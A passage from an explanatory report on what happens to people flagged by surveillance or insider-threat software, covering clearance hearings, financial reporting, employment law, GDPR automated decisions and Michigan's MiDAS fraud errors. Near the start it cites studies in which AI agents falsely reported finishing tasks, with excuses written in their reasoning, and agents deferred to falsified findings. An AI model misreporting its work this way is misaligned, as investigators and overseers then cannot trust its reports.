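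The test involved searching a whole workforce. A model given only one person's messages and asked to find signs of disloyalty may do worse, because it has no innocent colleagues to compare them with. The alert itself could also sway the model. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that whether an AI agent deferred to a false finding depended on the finding's stated source. Investigators should therefore leave the alert's severity and the security team's suspicions out of the model's instructions.

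A model's description of its own work is not reliable evidence either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that reported finishing a task when the system's records showed they had not. The rate of false success ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model. One reasoning model's written reasoning contained excuses for treating the task as complete instead of checking. Having another language model judge the agent's work did not reliably solve the problem. The rate was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% elsewhere. The study used tasks such as customer service, but an investigating agent that reports having read every message could be wrong in the same way.

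Before relying on a model's case against someone, the reviewer needs to see:

- the whole conversation around each quotation, with dates, and a software check that the quoted words match the original
- the original log entries, including the account, the device and the time zone
- a list of the searches and files opened, which the system should record automatically, with the searches that found nothing
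- the exact instructions that the investigator gave the model
- the messages that support an innocent explanation, which a separate run of the model should look for without seeing the first run's conclusions

A model that quoted only one sentence from Chen's emails would have been accurate but badly misleading. She wrote to her former colleague about the river data, "I will not tell anyone", and the judge did treat this promise as misconduct. But the colleague had asked her to keep quiet, the data were not confidential, and the office routinely shared such material with academics. Five months later, he asked for more. By then Chen had learned that her supervisor wanted to approve his requests, and she refused.

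The investigator should also run the same instructions on the messages of some randomly chosen colleagues, under pseudonyms and with legal approval, to estimate how often the model writes damning reports on innocent staff. Suppose it writes one on 90% of real leakers and 40% of innocent staff. The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, so for any of the 20 people who had opened the leaked document in the earlier example, a damning report would raise the chance of guilt only from 5% to about 11%.

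## Giving the flagged person notice and a hearing

An investigator who has checked the data and looked for innocent explanations still needs to hear from the flagged person. Whether the law requires this depends mainly on who is investigating. An engineer at a US defence contractor who is about to lose a security clearance can cross-examine witnesses before a judge, while a bank customer may never learn that the bank has reported their transfers to the authorities.

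### The statement of reasons

Contractors get a hearing because of the case of William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance over statements by people he was never allowed to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded with *Executive Order 10865, Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960), which still governs contractors' cases. Before making a revocation final, the government must normally give the person a written statement of reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, time to prepare, the right to a lawyer, and a chance to cross-examine accusers.

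The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992) gives a contractor 20 days from receiving the statement of allegations to send a sworn answer that admits or denies each one. A general denial doesn't count, and a hearing takes place only if the contractor or the government's lawyer asks for one. The government's lawyer can withdraw the allegations if the answer shows that they are unfounded, so someone flagged over a stranger's debt could end the case with a letter from the lender.

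Otherwise the case goes to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). The judges are Pentagon lawyers and cannot subpoena witnesses, as Jones explains in *DOHA Hearings*, so a supervisor who could clear the contractor but would rather not get involved can decline to testify. In one case Jones describes, 266 days passed between the statement of reasons and the decision, 43 of them during a government shutdown.

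A different order, President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995), covers military personnel and the department's civilian staff.

| | Contractors | Military and civilian staff |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 10865 | 12968 |
| Evidence they see | The documents the government's lawyer will use, before the hearing | The documents behind the decision, within 30 days of asking, as far as disclosure law allows |
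| Who hears them | A DOHA judge | A DOHA judge |
| Who decides | The same judge | An appeals board in the person's own service or agency, after the judge's recommendation |
| Further appeal | Three DOHA judges, who accept no new evidence | None; the board's decision is normally final |

The staff procedure's main weakness is that the judge who hears the witnesses only recommends a result, as the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Personal Appearance Program* confirms. Order 12968 also "creates no procedural or substantive rights", so an employee cannot sue on the order alone if an agency ignores it.

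Neither order requires notice when the alert arrives. Officials issue the statement of reasons only after they have investigated and could not conclude that the person should keep the clearance. A suspension can come sooner. For contractors, the regulation allows one when there is a reasonable basis for believing a threat is imminent. Contractors get no hearing under these rules if the government withdraws their interim clearance during an investigation, or if they lose access only to sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence.

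A contractor who loses their job can also lose the chance of a hearing. The case stops when the person no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, a judge has decided, or the clearance was suspended and the person has asked in writing for the case to continue. If an employer dismisses a flagged engineer the week after the statement arrives, the allegation may therefore go unanswered. A dismissed contractor whose clearance is suspended should send the written request at once.

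### A low standard of proof

The government must support a disputed allegation with substantial evidence, which a DOHA judge quoted by Jones defined as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". The contractor must then explain or mitigate the facts, and carries the final burden of persuasion. Under both systems, any remaining doubt counts against the person. If 100 contractors each faced an allegation that was 40% likely to be true, a judge could properly find against all of them, although about 60 would be innocent.

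The usual defence is that revoking a clearance is a response to a predicted risk, not a punishment for a crime. Under Order 10865, an adverse decision is also not a finding of disloyalty. This is a good reason to keep someone whose reliability is in doubt away from secrets, because a single spy can do enormous damage, but a much weaker reason to end the person's career, which is often the result. An employer that can move the person to unclassified work should do so while the case is pending.

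### Hearings by the investigators

DCSA, the agency that runs continuous vetting, also held some of the hearings for a little over a year. Its *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* shows that the procedure introduced in December 2024 covered military and civilian staff, as well as contractors for whom DCSA decides access to sensitive compartmented information.

In February 2026 the general counsel of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) ended the arrangement. The department's *Legal Determination* (2026) relies on Order 12968, which requires a hearing before an authority "other than the investigating entity". It also finds that DCSA failed to respect the right to a lawyer, allow supporting witnesses, and hand over evidence on time. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon legal opinion ends DCSA security clearance hearing program* (2026) reports that a Justice Department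 opinion in May reached the same conclusion about DCSA and extended it to intelligence agencies that investigate their own staff.

The memorandum voided all decisions based on DCSA's own hearings and sent the cases to DOHA. People who lost may get a remedy if DOHA finds that they were denied due process, but DOHA can also order a new hearing for people who won if it sees a reasonable likelihood that an error harmed national security. This leaves the people who won worse off, since someone who was wrongly flagged and then cleared may have to clear their name again because the government chose the wrong hearing officer.

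### How often people win

The government doesn't publish how often flagged clearance holders keep their clearances. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports that DCSA adjudicated 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, or 0.2%. These figures combine new applicants with people flagged by continuous vetting, so they don't give the odds for either group.

Those who reach a DOHA judge do much worse. Hakamaa, a former background investigator, reports that DOHA published summaries of 627 cases in a recent year, about a quarter fewer appeals than the year before. Financial problems outnumbered all other issues combined, and DOHA upheld most of the denials based on them. But people with an easy answer, such as a debt that was never theirs, will often have settled the matter before reaching a judge.

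The Department of Energy runs its own hearings for people with access to nuclear secrets. Its *Summary of Decisions* (2026) for one week in February lists two wins and one loss, and its list for a week in March has one win and two losses. Three wins in six cases are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that refits nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. When he appealed, an official of the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that the Navy had not shown it had weighed the evidence properly.

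In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the Navy was right to refuse Egan a security clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, whether it had followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to another post. The majority reasoned that the board asks which side's case is more likely, while clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

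In his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Justice White pointed out that the Navy could have kept the case from the Merit Systems Protection Board by using a separate national-security procedure, which would have required an internal hearing on the reasons for dismissal. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that the case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute, and that officials have since cited it to claim far broader presidential power.

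Courts have nonetheless read it broadly. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* recounts that in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear an employee's claims that the government had revoked his clearance unconstitutionally. Someone flagged because of ethnicity could have a strong discrimination claim over an ordinary dismissal but be unable to get a court to hear a claim over a lost clearance.

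In a more recent case, the administration cancelled the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that it had done so "without any of the process that is afforded to others" and temporarily blocked the cancellation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge could hear the claim because Zaid challenged the lack of any individual procedure, not the merits of a security judgment.

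The government appealed. The Knight Institute, which supports Zaid, reported that the judges heard arguments on 14 May 2026. They had not ruled by June. In the related cases about law firms, the Justice Department's lawyer argued that courts have no authority to review clearances at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. If Zaid wins, a flagged person who received no procedure could go to court, but one who had a hearing and lost still could not ask a judge to reweigh the evidence.

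Dismissal is a separate matter from the clearance. In July 2026 another federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let some dismissed officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had dismissed them over their work on diversity programmes, not because of an alert. Law360 reported in August that the government had asked the full court to reconsider.

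### Traders, brokers and bank customers

When an employer's software flags a trader's purchase, the trader usually hears about it first from the employer. In a US internal inquiry, the firm's lawyer should begin by explaining that the lawyer represents the firm, not the trader, and that the firm may pass on whatever the trader says. Lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The trader has no general right to see the alert. FINRA, the industry body that licenses and disciplines US brokers, can bar brokers from the industry for refusing to answer its questions.

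If the firm dismisses a broker, it must file a Form U5 with FINRA within 30 days and give the broker a copy. The form states why the broker left and discloses any internal review for fraud or breaking investment rules. The firm does not have to hold a hearing first or prove the allegation to anyone. The broker can add a comment, but the next employer will see the accusation, and the public may see it on FINRA's website. A false positive that one conversation could have cleared up can therefore follow a broker from job to job.

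British firms must similarly report serious misconduct from the past six years in references for regulated staff. Under the FCA's guidance, which is fairer on this point, a firm should normally have given the employee a chance to comment on the allegation.

A regulator's notice comes much later. Near the end of an investigation, staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, usually send a Wells notice, which tells the recipient what charges the staff intend to recommend and invites a written reply. The notice is SEC policy, not a constitutional right, and the staff decide how much of their file to show. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, promised recipients at least four weeks to respond and a meeting with senior staff. The notice can harm a registered broker before anything is proven, because the broker has to report it on the industry's licensing record.

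If the SEC sues for insider trading, it has to show that the violation more likely than not occurred. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a defendant facing a financial penalty for fraud has had the right to a jury trial in federal court. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the defendant sees the evidence and can appeal.

In the UK, the FCA does not have to tell people that it is investigating them for market abuse. When it decides to act, it sends a warning notice that allows at least 14 days for a reply. It must normally disclose the evidence it relied on and anything that might undermine its case. A committee separate from the investigators decides contested cases, and the person can take the case to an independent tribunal, which considers it afresh on the balance of probabilities.

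A person named in a suspicious activity report may never get notice of it. US banks and brokers must file these reports with the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts. Federal law forbids them to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, and protects them from lawsuits over it. In the UK, an employee who tips off a customer about a money-laundering report can go to prison for up to two years.

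The secrecy covers the report but not the bank statements or other records behind it. Before deciding whether to file, the bank can ask the customer ordinary questions, such as what a large transfer was for. Once it has filed, the customer has nothing to contest, because no official has accused them and no hearing will take place. If the bank closes the account, its letter may give no reason. For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, UK providers must normally give 90 days' notice of closure and a specific explanation. Exceptions, including one for suspected serious crime, deny these protections to the customers whom surveillance is most likely to have flagged.

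### Private employees

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time, even by mistake, unless the reason is one the law forbids, such as discrimination. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probation period. Unionised workers usually have a contract that requires just cause, and can ask for a union representative in an interview that might lead to discipline. Most government employees can at least hear the charge and the evidence and reply before dismissal.

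The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. An employer investigating a theft can ask a particular employee to take one, but only if it reasonably suspects that employee and explains why in writing at least 48 hours beforehand. It cannot dismiss the employee on the result alone. No federal law gives the same protection to someone flagged by an anomaly detector, though the detector's alerts may be no better as evidence than a polygraph result.

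European employees can usually make the employer justify the dismissal.

| | Before dismissal | What the employer must show | Where to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Written allegation, normally with the evidence, and a meeting | A genuine belief in misconduct, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation | Internal appeal, then an employment tribunal |
| France | A letter and a meeting at least five working days later | A real and serious cause | A labour court |
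| Germany, on suspicion alone | A chance to answer the specific suspicion | Strong suspicion based on objective facts | A labour court, within three weeks |

Under the British test, an employer that investigates properly and reaches a reasonable but mistaken conclusion can win. But when the charge could end a career, tribunals expect investigators to look as hard for evidence of innocence as for evidence of guilt, a point the Court of Appeal made in a nurse's case in 2010. For Maya Ortiz, the engineer who copied 400 files, that would include calling her team leader. Protection against unfair dismissal now starts only after two years in the job, and that period falls to six months in January 2027.

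### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

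Whether an alert counts as a decision under Article 22 depends on how it is used. In the SCHUFA case (December 2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say that the other had made the decision. By the same reasoning, a vendor could be making the decision if an employer nearly always follows its risk scores, although the court has not ruled on an insider-risk product.

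In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had used her data. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

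The most useful rulings for someone flagged by software came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023. Uber had cut off several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems detected what it considered fraud. In one message, Uber accused a driver of using software to manipulate the app. A lower court had accepted Uber's defence that staff in its Krakow office had reviewed the cases. The appeal court found the human review little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge or what they had done, and nobody had heard the drivers. It required Uber to explain the decisions.

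Uber also argued that an explanation would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. The court accepted that a company may withhold some information, but not that Uber could tell the drivers almost nothing. In a parallel case it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used a fraud-probability score. An employer that wants to rely on human review should therefore be able to show who reviewed the alert, what they looked at besides the score, and what the flagged person said. If reviewers upheld nearly every test alert that had a known innocent explanation, that would be strong evidence against the employer.

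Genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The employee can still request their personal data under the GDPR's right of access, and the employer must normally respond within a month. The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22 to allow more fully automated decisions, but people can ask for a human to review them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for employers that use AI to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or to decide on dismissal. They will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

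California has the closest American equivalent. From January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for decisions such as suspension or dismissal must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer can interpret the output, consider other information and change the result. Companies can withhold details that would weaken their security or fraud detection, an exception that insider-threat teams are likely to use. Separate state rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated employment decisions. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have restricted dismissal by software.

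### Telling the suspect without losing the evidence

Warning a flagged person early gives a thief time to delete files, alert an accomplice or leave the country, but it also gives an innocent person the chance to explain and end the inquiry. In the imaginary company whose software flagged 8 thieves and 99 innocent people, telling nobody would protect the evidence against the 8 thieves but make the 99 innocent people wait to explain themselves.

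The employer can avoid most of the conflict by copying the evidence first. Once it has saved the logs, the mailbox and an image of the laptop, the employee cannot destroy those records, and asking about the files is much less risky. This works for Maya because copying 400 files leaves a complete record on the employer's systems. It works less well for a leaker who uses a private phone, or when the employer has not identified everyone in a ring of traders.

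Delaying notice is easier to defend when somebody outside the investigation approves the delay and it has an end date. US federal judges can let agents search a property without telling the owner at the time, but the agents must give notice within 30 days unless a judge extends the period. The European Court of Human Rights accepted delayed notice in a workplace case, *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket with large unexplained losses secretly filmed its tills for ten days and dismissed staff it caught stealing. The court found no breach of privacy, because the manager had reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and the filming was short and limited. It warned that a slight suspicion would not be enough, and an alert that is right one time in 200 provides only that.

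Some evidence has to stay secret even at the hearing. Under Order 10865 and its regulations, a DOHA judge can consider classified records or a confidential informant's statement if the contractor receives a summary as detailed as national security permits. The decision-maker must take into account that the contractor could not challenge the original. Only the department head can make the final decision against the contractor, after personally reviewing the case. This is a clever safeguard because it makes secret evidence harder to use. Staff under Order 12968 have less protection. An agency head or deputy can withhold a procedural step by certifying that it would reveal classified information, and nobody can contest the certificate.

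Britain also uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person in closed sessions. After seeing it, they generally cannot speak to the person without permission, so an advocate who learns that the case rests on a meeting on a certain date may be unable to ask where the person was that day. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough to give their advocate useful instructions.

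The same protection does not always extend to jobs. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin in a terrorism investigation, although nobody suggested that Tariq was involved. In 2011 the Supreme Court let the government defend against his discrimination claim with secret evidence without giving him even its gist.

American clearance holders can hire a lawyer who has a clearance, but the government decides which lawyers get one. The Knight Institute argues that revoking lawyers' clearances, as happened to Mark Zaid, makes it harder for people in national security cases to find a lawyer. A cleared advocate protects the flagged person only if the accusing agency cannot remove the advocate.

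A summary is usually the best of these compromises, provided it is specific enough for an innocent person to answer. If Maya is told "You copied 400 files from the project archive to a USB drive on Thursday evening," she can name the team leader who asked her to do it, and the summary reveals nothing about the detector's threshold or the rule that flagged her. "You handled company data in an unusual way" would be too vague for her to answer.

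## Putting a wrong accusation right

A flagged person who wins a hearing may already have lost months of pay, their job or their reputation. Employers rarely publish what happens to staff they accused by mistake. The best measurements of this harm come from Michigan, where a state benefits system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

### Michigan's automated accusations

During the recession that began in 2007, unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3%. By 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency responded by commissioning the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million, to check claims and look for fraud.

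MiDAS searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers reported. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the program could create false mismatches by spreading a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across all its weeks. A welder might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would calculate earnings of $500 for every week, so the welder would seem to have worked while claiming benefits. The program then sent an online questionnaire and recorded a finding of fraud if nobody answered within ten days. Many people had stopped checking their online accounts because they were back at work.

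The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Claimants had to repay the benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, and the agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the main lawsuit, had received benefits for about six months. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that in December 2014 the agency accused him of concealing information and told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had sent, accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and returned his money.

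The state re-examined the accusations in stages. The final row of figures comes from Robert Charette's 2018 article on MiDAS in *IEEE Spectrum*.

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Some of the 53,633 cases flagged from late 2013 to mid-2015 | 93% |
| Second review, early 2017 | Part of a batch of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | 40,195 decided by the computer alone; 22,589 with some human involvement | 85%; 44% |

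Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first figure, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported the second. The completed review found that about 15% of the accusations made by the computer alone were correct, compared with 56% of those in which staff took part. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap is not an exact measure of their contribution.

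Another widely quoted figure, the 92% error rate for MiDAS, is less reliable. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives this rate because the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so the rate could overstate the errors among all accusations, but it was still a strong reason to investigate.

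If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random check of just 20 would almost certainly have found at least ten mistakes. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting MiDAS decide cases alone.

### What the courts gave back

Bauserman and two other claimants sued in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late and that they had other remedies. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took a person's property. Bauserman had sued in time, but one of the other two had not.

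In July 2022 the same court held, 4–3, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another adequate remedy exists. It found that the benefits appeal process was not an adequate remedy, because the plaintiffs' complaint was that the agency had taken their property without a fair procedure. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create a damages remedy.

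The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. The agency counted about 40,000 wrongly accused people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* puts the number who shared the money at just over 3,000. That is an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees. The settlement covered people from whom the agency had taken money without a hearing, but the time limit excluded those who first lost money before March 2015, including the people MiDAS harmed earliest.

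The judge called the result "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). He could say so only because the time limit had already excluded so many people.

Putting humans back in charge brought a different problem, a backlog of cases. A later audit, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, since criminals targeted benefit systems heavily during the pandemic, but honest claimants among them received no money from the agency while they waited for a review.

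### How far Michigan's experience applies to staff

The share of an employer's accusations that are wrong may differ from the 85% for MiDAS. MiDAS issued findings, while insider-threat software normally raises alerts for an analyst to judge. MiDAS's errors also had particular causes, such as averaging earnings. But benefit fraud is far more common than theft of secrets, so a detector looking for spies would have a less favourable base rate.

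Employers can also make Michigan's mistake of treating silence as guilt. A suspended employee often loses access to work email, so a request for an explanation sent there will go unanswered, as Michigan's questionnaires did. An employer can also move closer to Michigan's design by letting a high score lock someone's account automatically, because the penalty then comes before the review. The legal remedy in *Bauserman* does not apply to the private sector, because the case concerned the duties of a state government.

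### Suspended without pay

FBI employees must hold a top secret clearance. When the bureau suspends an employee's clearance, it also suspends the employee indefinitely without pay. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024) cites FBI data listing 106 employees whose suspensions had lasted six months or more in the previous five years. On average, 527 days passed before the FBI decided the case or the employee left.

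That average leaves out suspensions that ended within six months, so a typical suspension is shorter. It also leaves out the time an appeal takes. One employee waited 15 months for the FBI to revoke his clearance and another four months for the information behind the decision. He had gone unpaid for more than two years, and his request for reconsideration was still pending.

The memo did not judge how many of the 106 had done anything wrong. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) gives some indication. From 2018 to 2022 the FBI's security division carried out 1,150 clearance investigations and revoked 243 clearances, about one for every five investigations. The rest did not all end in exoneration, because some people resign first and some cases take years. GAO also reviewed four complaints that the FBI had acted against someone's clearance in retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. In three,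 the inspector general found that the FBI would have acted anyway, because of conduct such as theft or disclosing classified information. The fourth did not concern a clearance decision.

Most of these cases came from security concerns that people raised, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of software. But an alert from continuous vetting can lead to the same suspension. The inspector general also warned that an agency could misuse the process to push someone into resigning, by suspending their clearance and leaving them unpaid for months.

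A Justice Department rule already required monthly reports on any suspension longer than 90 days. The FBI admitted that it had stopped sending them, apparently during the pandemic. The inspector general recommended that someone review those reports, and that employees be able to file a retaliation claim after a year's suspension and receive written notice of that right. The inspector general also recommended that people who claim retaliation keep their jobs during the inquiry as far as practicable, but did not recommend a maximum length for suspensions or pay for everyone suspended.

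The department changed its policy in July 2024. Employees now have 90 days instead of 30 to appeal a clearance decision they believe to be retaliatory, and they no longer have to ask the FBI to reconsider first. GAO found that the new policy still did not require the department to take corrective action when the inspector general upheld a complaint. By the end of 2025, GAO's recommendation on that point was no longer among the open items in the Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding Government Accountability Office & Inspector General* (2026). The same list shows the inspector general's recommendation about suspensions of over a year as on hold, but under the number of a memo about evidence at shootings. This is probably a clerical error, and it makes the recommendation's true status unclear.

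Some employees have won money. Marcus Allen, an FBI employee who had questioned the bureau's leadership, got his clearance back after 27 months. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general criticizes FBI for suspending whistleblower over Jan. 6 questions* reports that Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at the time, told Congress that keeping Allen on unpaid leave for so long "was consistent with policy". Allen's agreement promised full back pay but required him to resign. Nearly a year later, the FBI had still not paid everything it owed, according to *FBI Whistleblower Settlements* (2025), a letter from Empower Oversight, the group that represents him.

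The letter also sets out eight settlements reached in August 2025. All include a lump sum for damages, and three return the employee to duty. Four restore back pay with interest, leave and pension contributions, payable within 30 days of the employee returning to work and submitting the necessary information. These are good terms, but an ordinary flagged employee could not count on them. The agents had accused the FBI of politicising its work under President Biden, and the settlements followed a change of administration and pressure from a senior senator. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FBI agents who had accused bureau of politicization during Biden administration reach* (2025) notes that the same FBI leadership was dismissing experienced senior executives at the time.

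### Clearing a name in finance

Nelson Obus, a New York fund manager, spent 12 years contesting an accusation of insider trading. The SEC alleged that Thomas Strickland, who worked for a General Electric company, told Peter Black, an analyst at Obus's firm, about a takeover of SunSource, an industrial supplier, in 2001. It said that Obus traded on the tip in a scheme worth $1.3 million.

The SEC sent its first subpoenas in 2002 and sued in 2006, according to Obus's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2014). A judge threw the case out in 2010, but an appeals court revived it. The SEC's *Jury Finds T. Bradley Strickland, Peter Black, and Nelson Obus Not Liable* (2014) reports that a jury found all three men not liable in May 2014 after a two-week trial. Outside the courtroom, Obus complained of a "12-year campaign of regulatory overreach", according to The Star's *SEC loses insider trading case against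 New York fund manager* (2014).

It is not clear whether a surveillance alert or a human tip first drew the SEC's attention to the trades. The case therefore shows what a failed accusation costs, but not how often software is wrong. The verdict means only that the SEC did not prove its case. Obus could afford to wait for the verdict, but a junior trader facing the same allegation might well have settled.

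Bank customers seldom get a verdict of any kind. In 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from eight banks showing that they had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total. The banks attributed about 4,000 of those closures to "risk appetite", meaning they considered the customers too risky to keep. Neither number measures how often the banks were wrong, because many of the businesses had stopped trading and some of those considered too risky were laundering money.

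For US brokers, the damaging record is the Form U5, which a firm must amend within 30 days of learning that anything on it is inaccurate or incomplete. If the firm refuses, the broker can ask an arbitration panel to order a change. Suing for defamation is harder and has almost no chance of success in New York, where the state's highest court ruled in 2007 that firms have complete immunity for what they write on the form.

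If corrections are too easy to get, true accusations can be erased along with false ones. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to remove customers' complaints from their public records. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), they found that these brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Some of the deleted complaints must have been true. An arbitrator should therefore hear from the person who made the accusation before erasing it.

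British employers can also record a suspected employee with Cifas, a non-profit body whose members share data about fraud. Its database of dishonest staff covers conduct such as stealing customer data or lying on a job application. Other members search it when they recruit, and an entry can last six years. The employer needs evidence clear enough to take confidently to the police, but not a conviction. Someone who disputes an entry complains first to the employer that made it and then to Cifas, which can have it removed. An employee generally cannot then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as a bank customer with a fraud marker can, because the ombudsman handles customers' complaints.

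Successful complaints would be a poor measure of errors in such a database, because an applicant who receives an unexplained rejection may never find out that the entry exists. If 30 of 300 entries a year were mistakes and only ten of the people affected found out and complained, the error rate calculated from complaints would be about 3%, when the true rate was 10%.

### Effects on everyone else

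Monitoring also affects staff who never trigger an alert. A 2023 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, found that electronic performance monitoring increases stress, and found no evidence that it improves performance. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive. Performance monitoring has a different purpose from insider-threat surveillance, but employees may not feel the difference when the same software records their screens.

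The best evidence for monitoring comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, examines 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software that looks for theft by waiting staff. It reports that identifiable theft fell by about 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the gain came from existing staff behaving differently, not from replacing them. But a till records nearly everything that matters about a sale, so looking for theft there is much simpler than searching an engineer's files for signs of disloyalty.

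In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, by contrast, 200 American employees were given tasks and a chance to cheat, and those told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people taking less responsibility for their own conduct when they feel watched. Together the studies suggest that monitoring can deter a specific, easily recorded theft while weakening staff's general sense of obligation. None of them measured how many people resigned because of a mistaken accusation.

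Investigations can also discourage people from speaking. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Practices and Procedures* (2026) describes interviews in which the FBI's security staff asked an employee's co-workers whether he had voiced support for President Trump or objected to Covid vaccination. He had entered a restricted area near the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so the FBI had a real security question to settle. An internal FBI review found that investigators may have asked irrelevant questions in 22 of 1,216 investigations, or under 2%. The inspector general still considered the risk serious, because such questions affect how employees think the bureau judges them. A colleague who has been asked them may be slower to report a concern or to vouch for a flagged friend.

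### Six repairs

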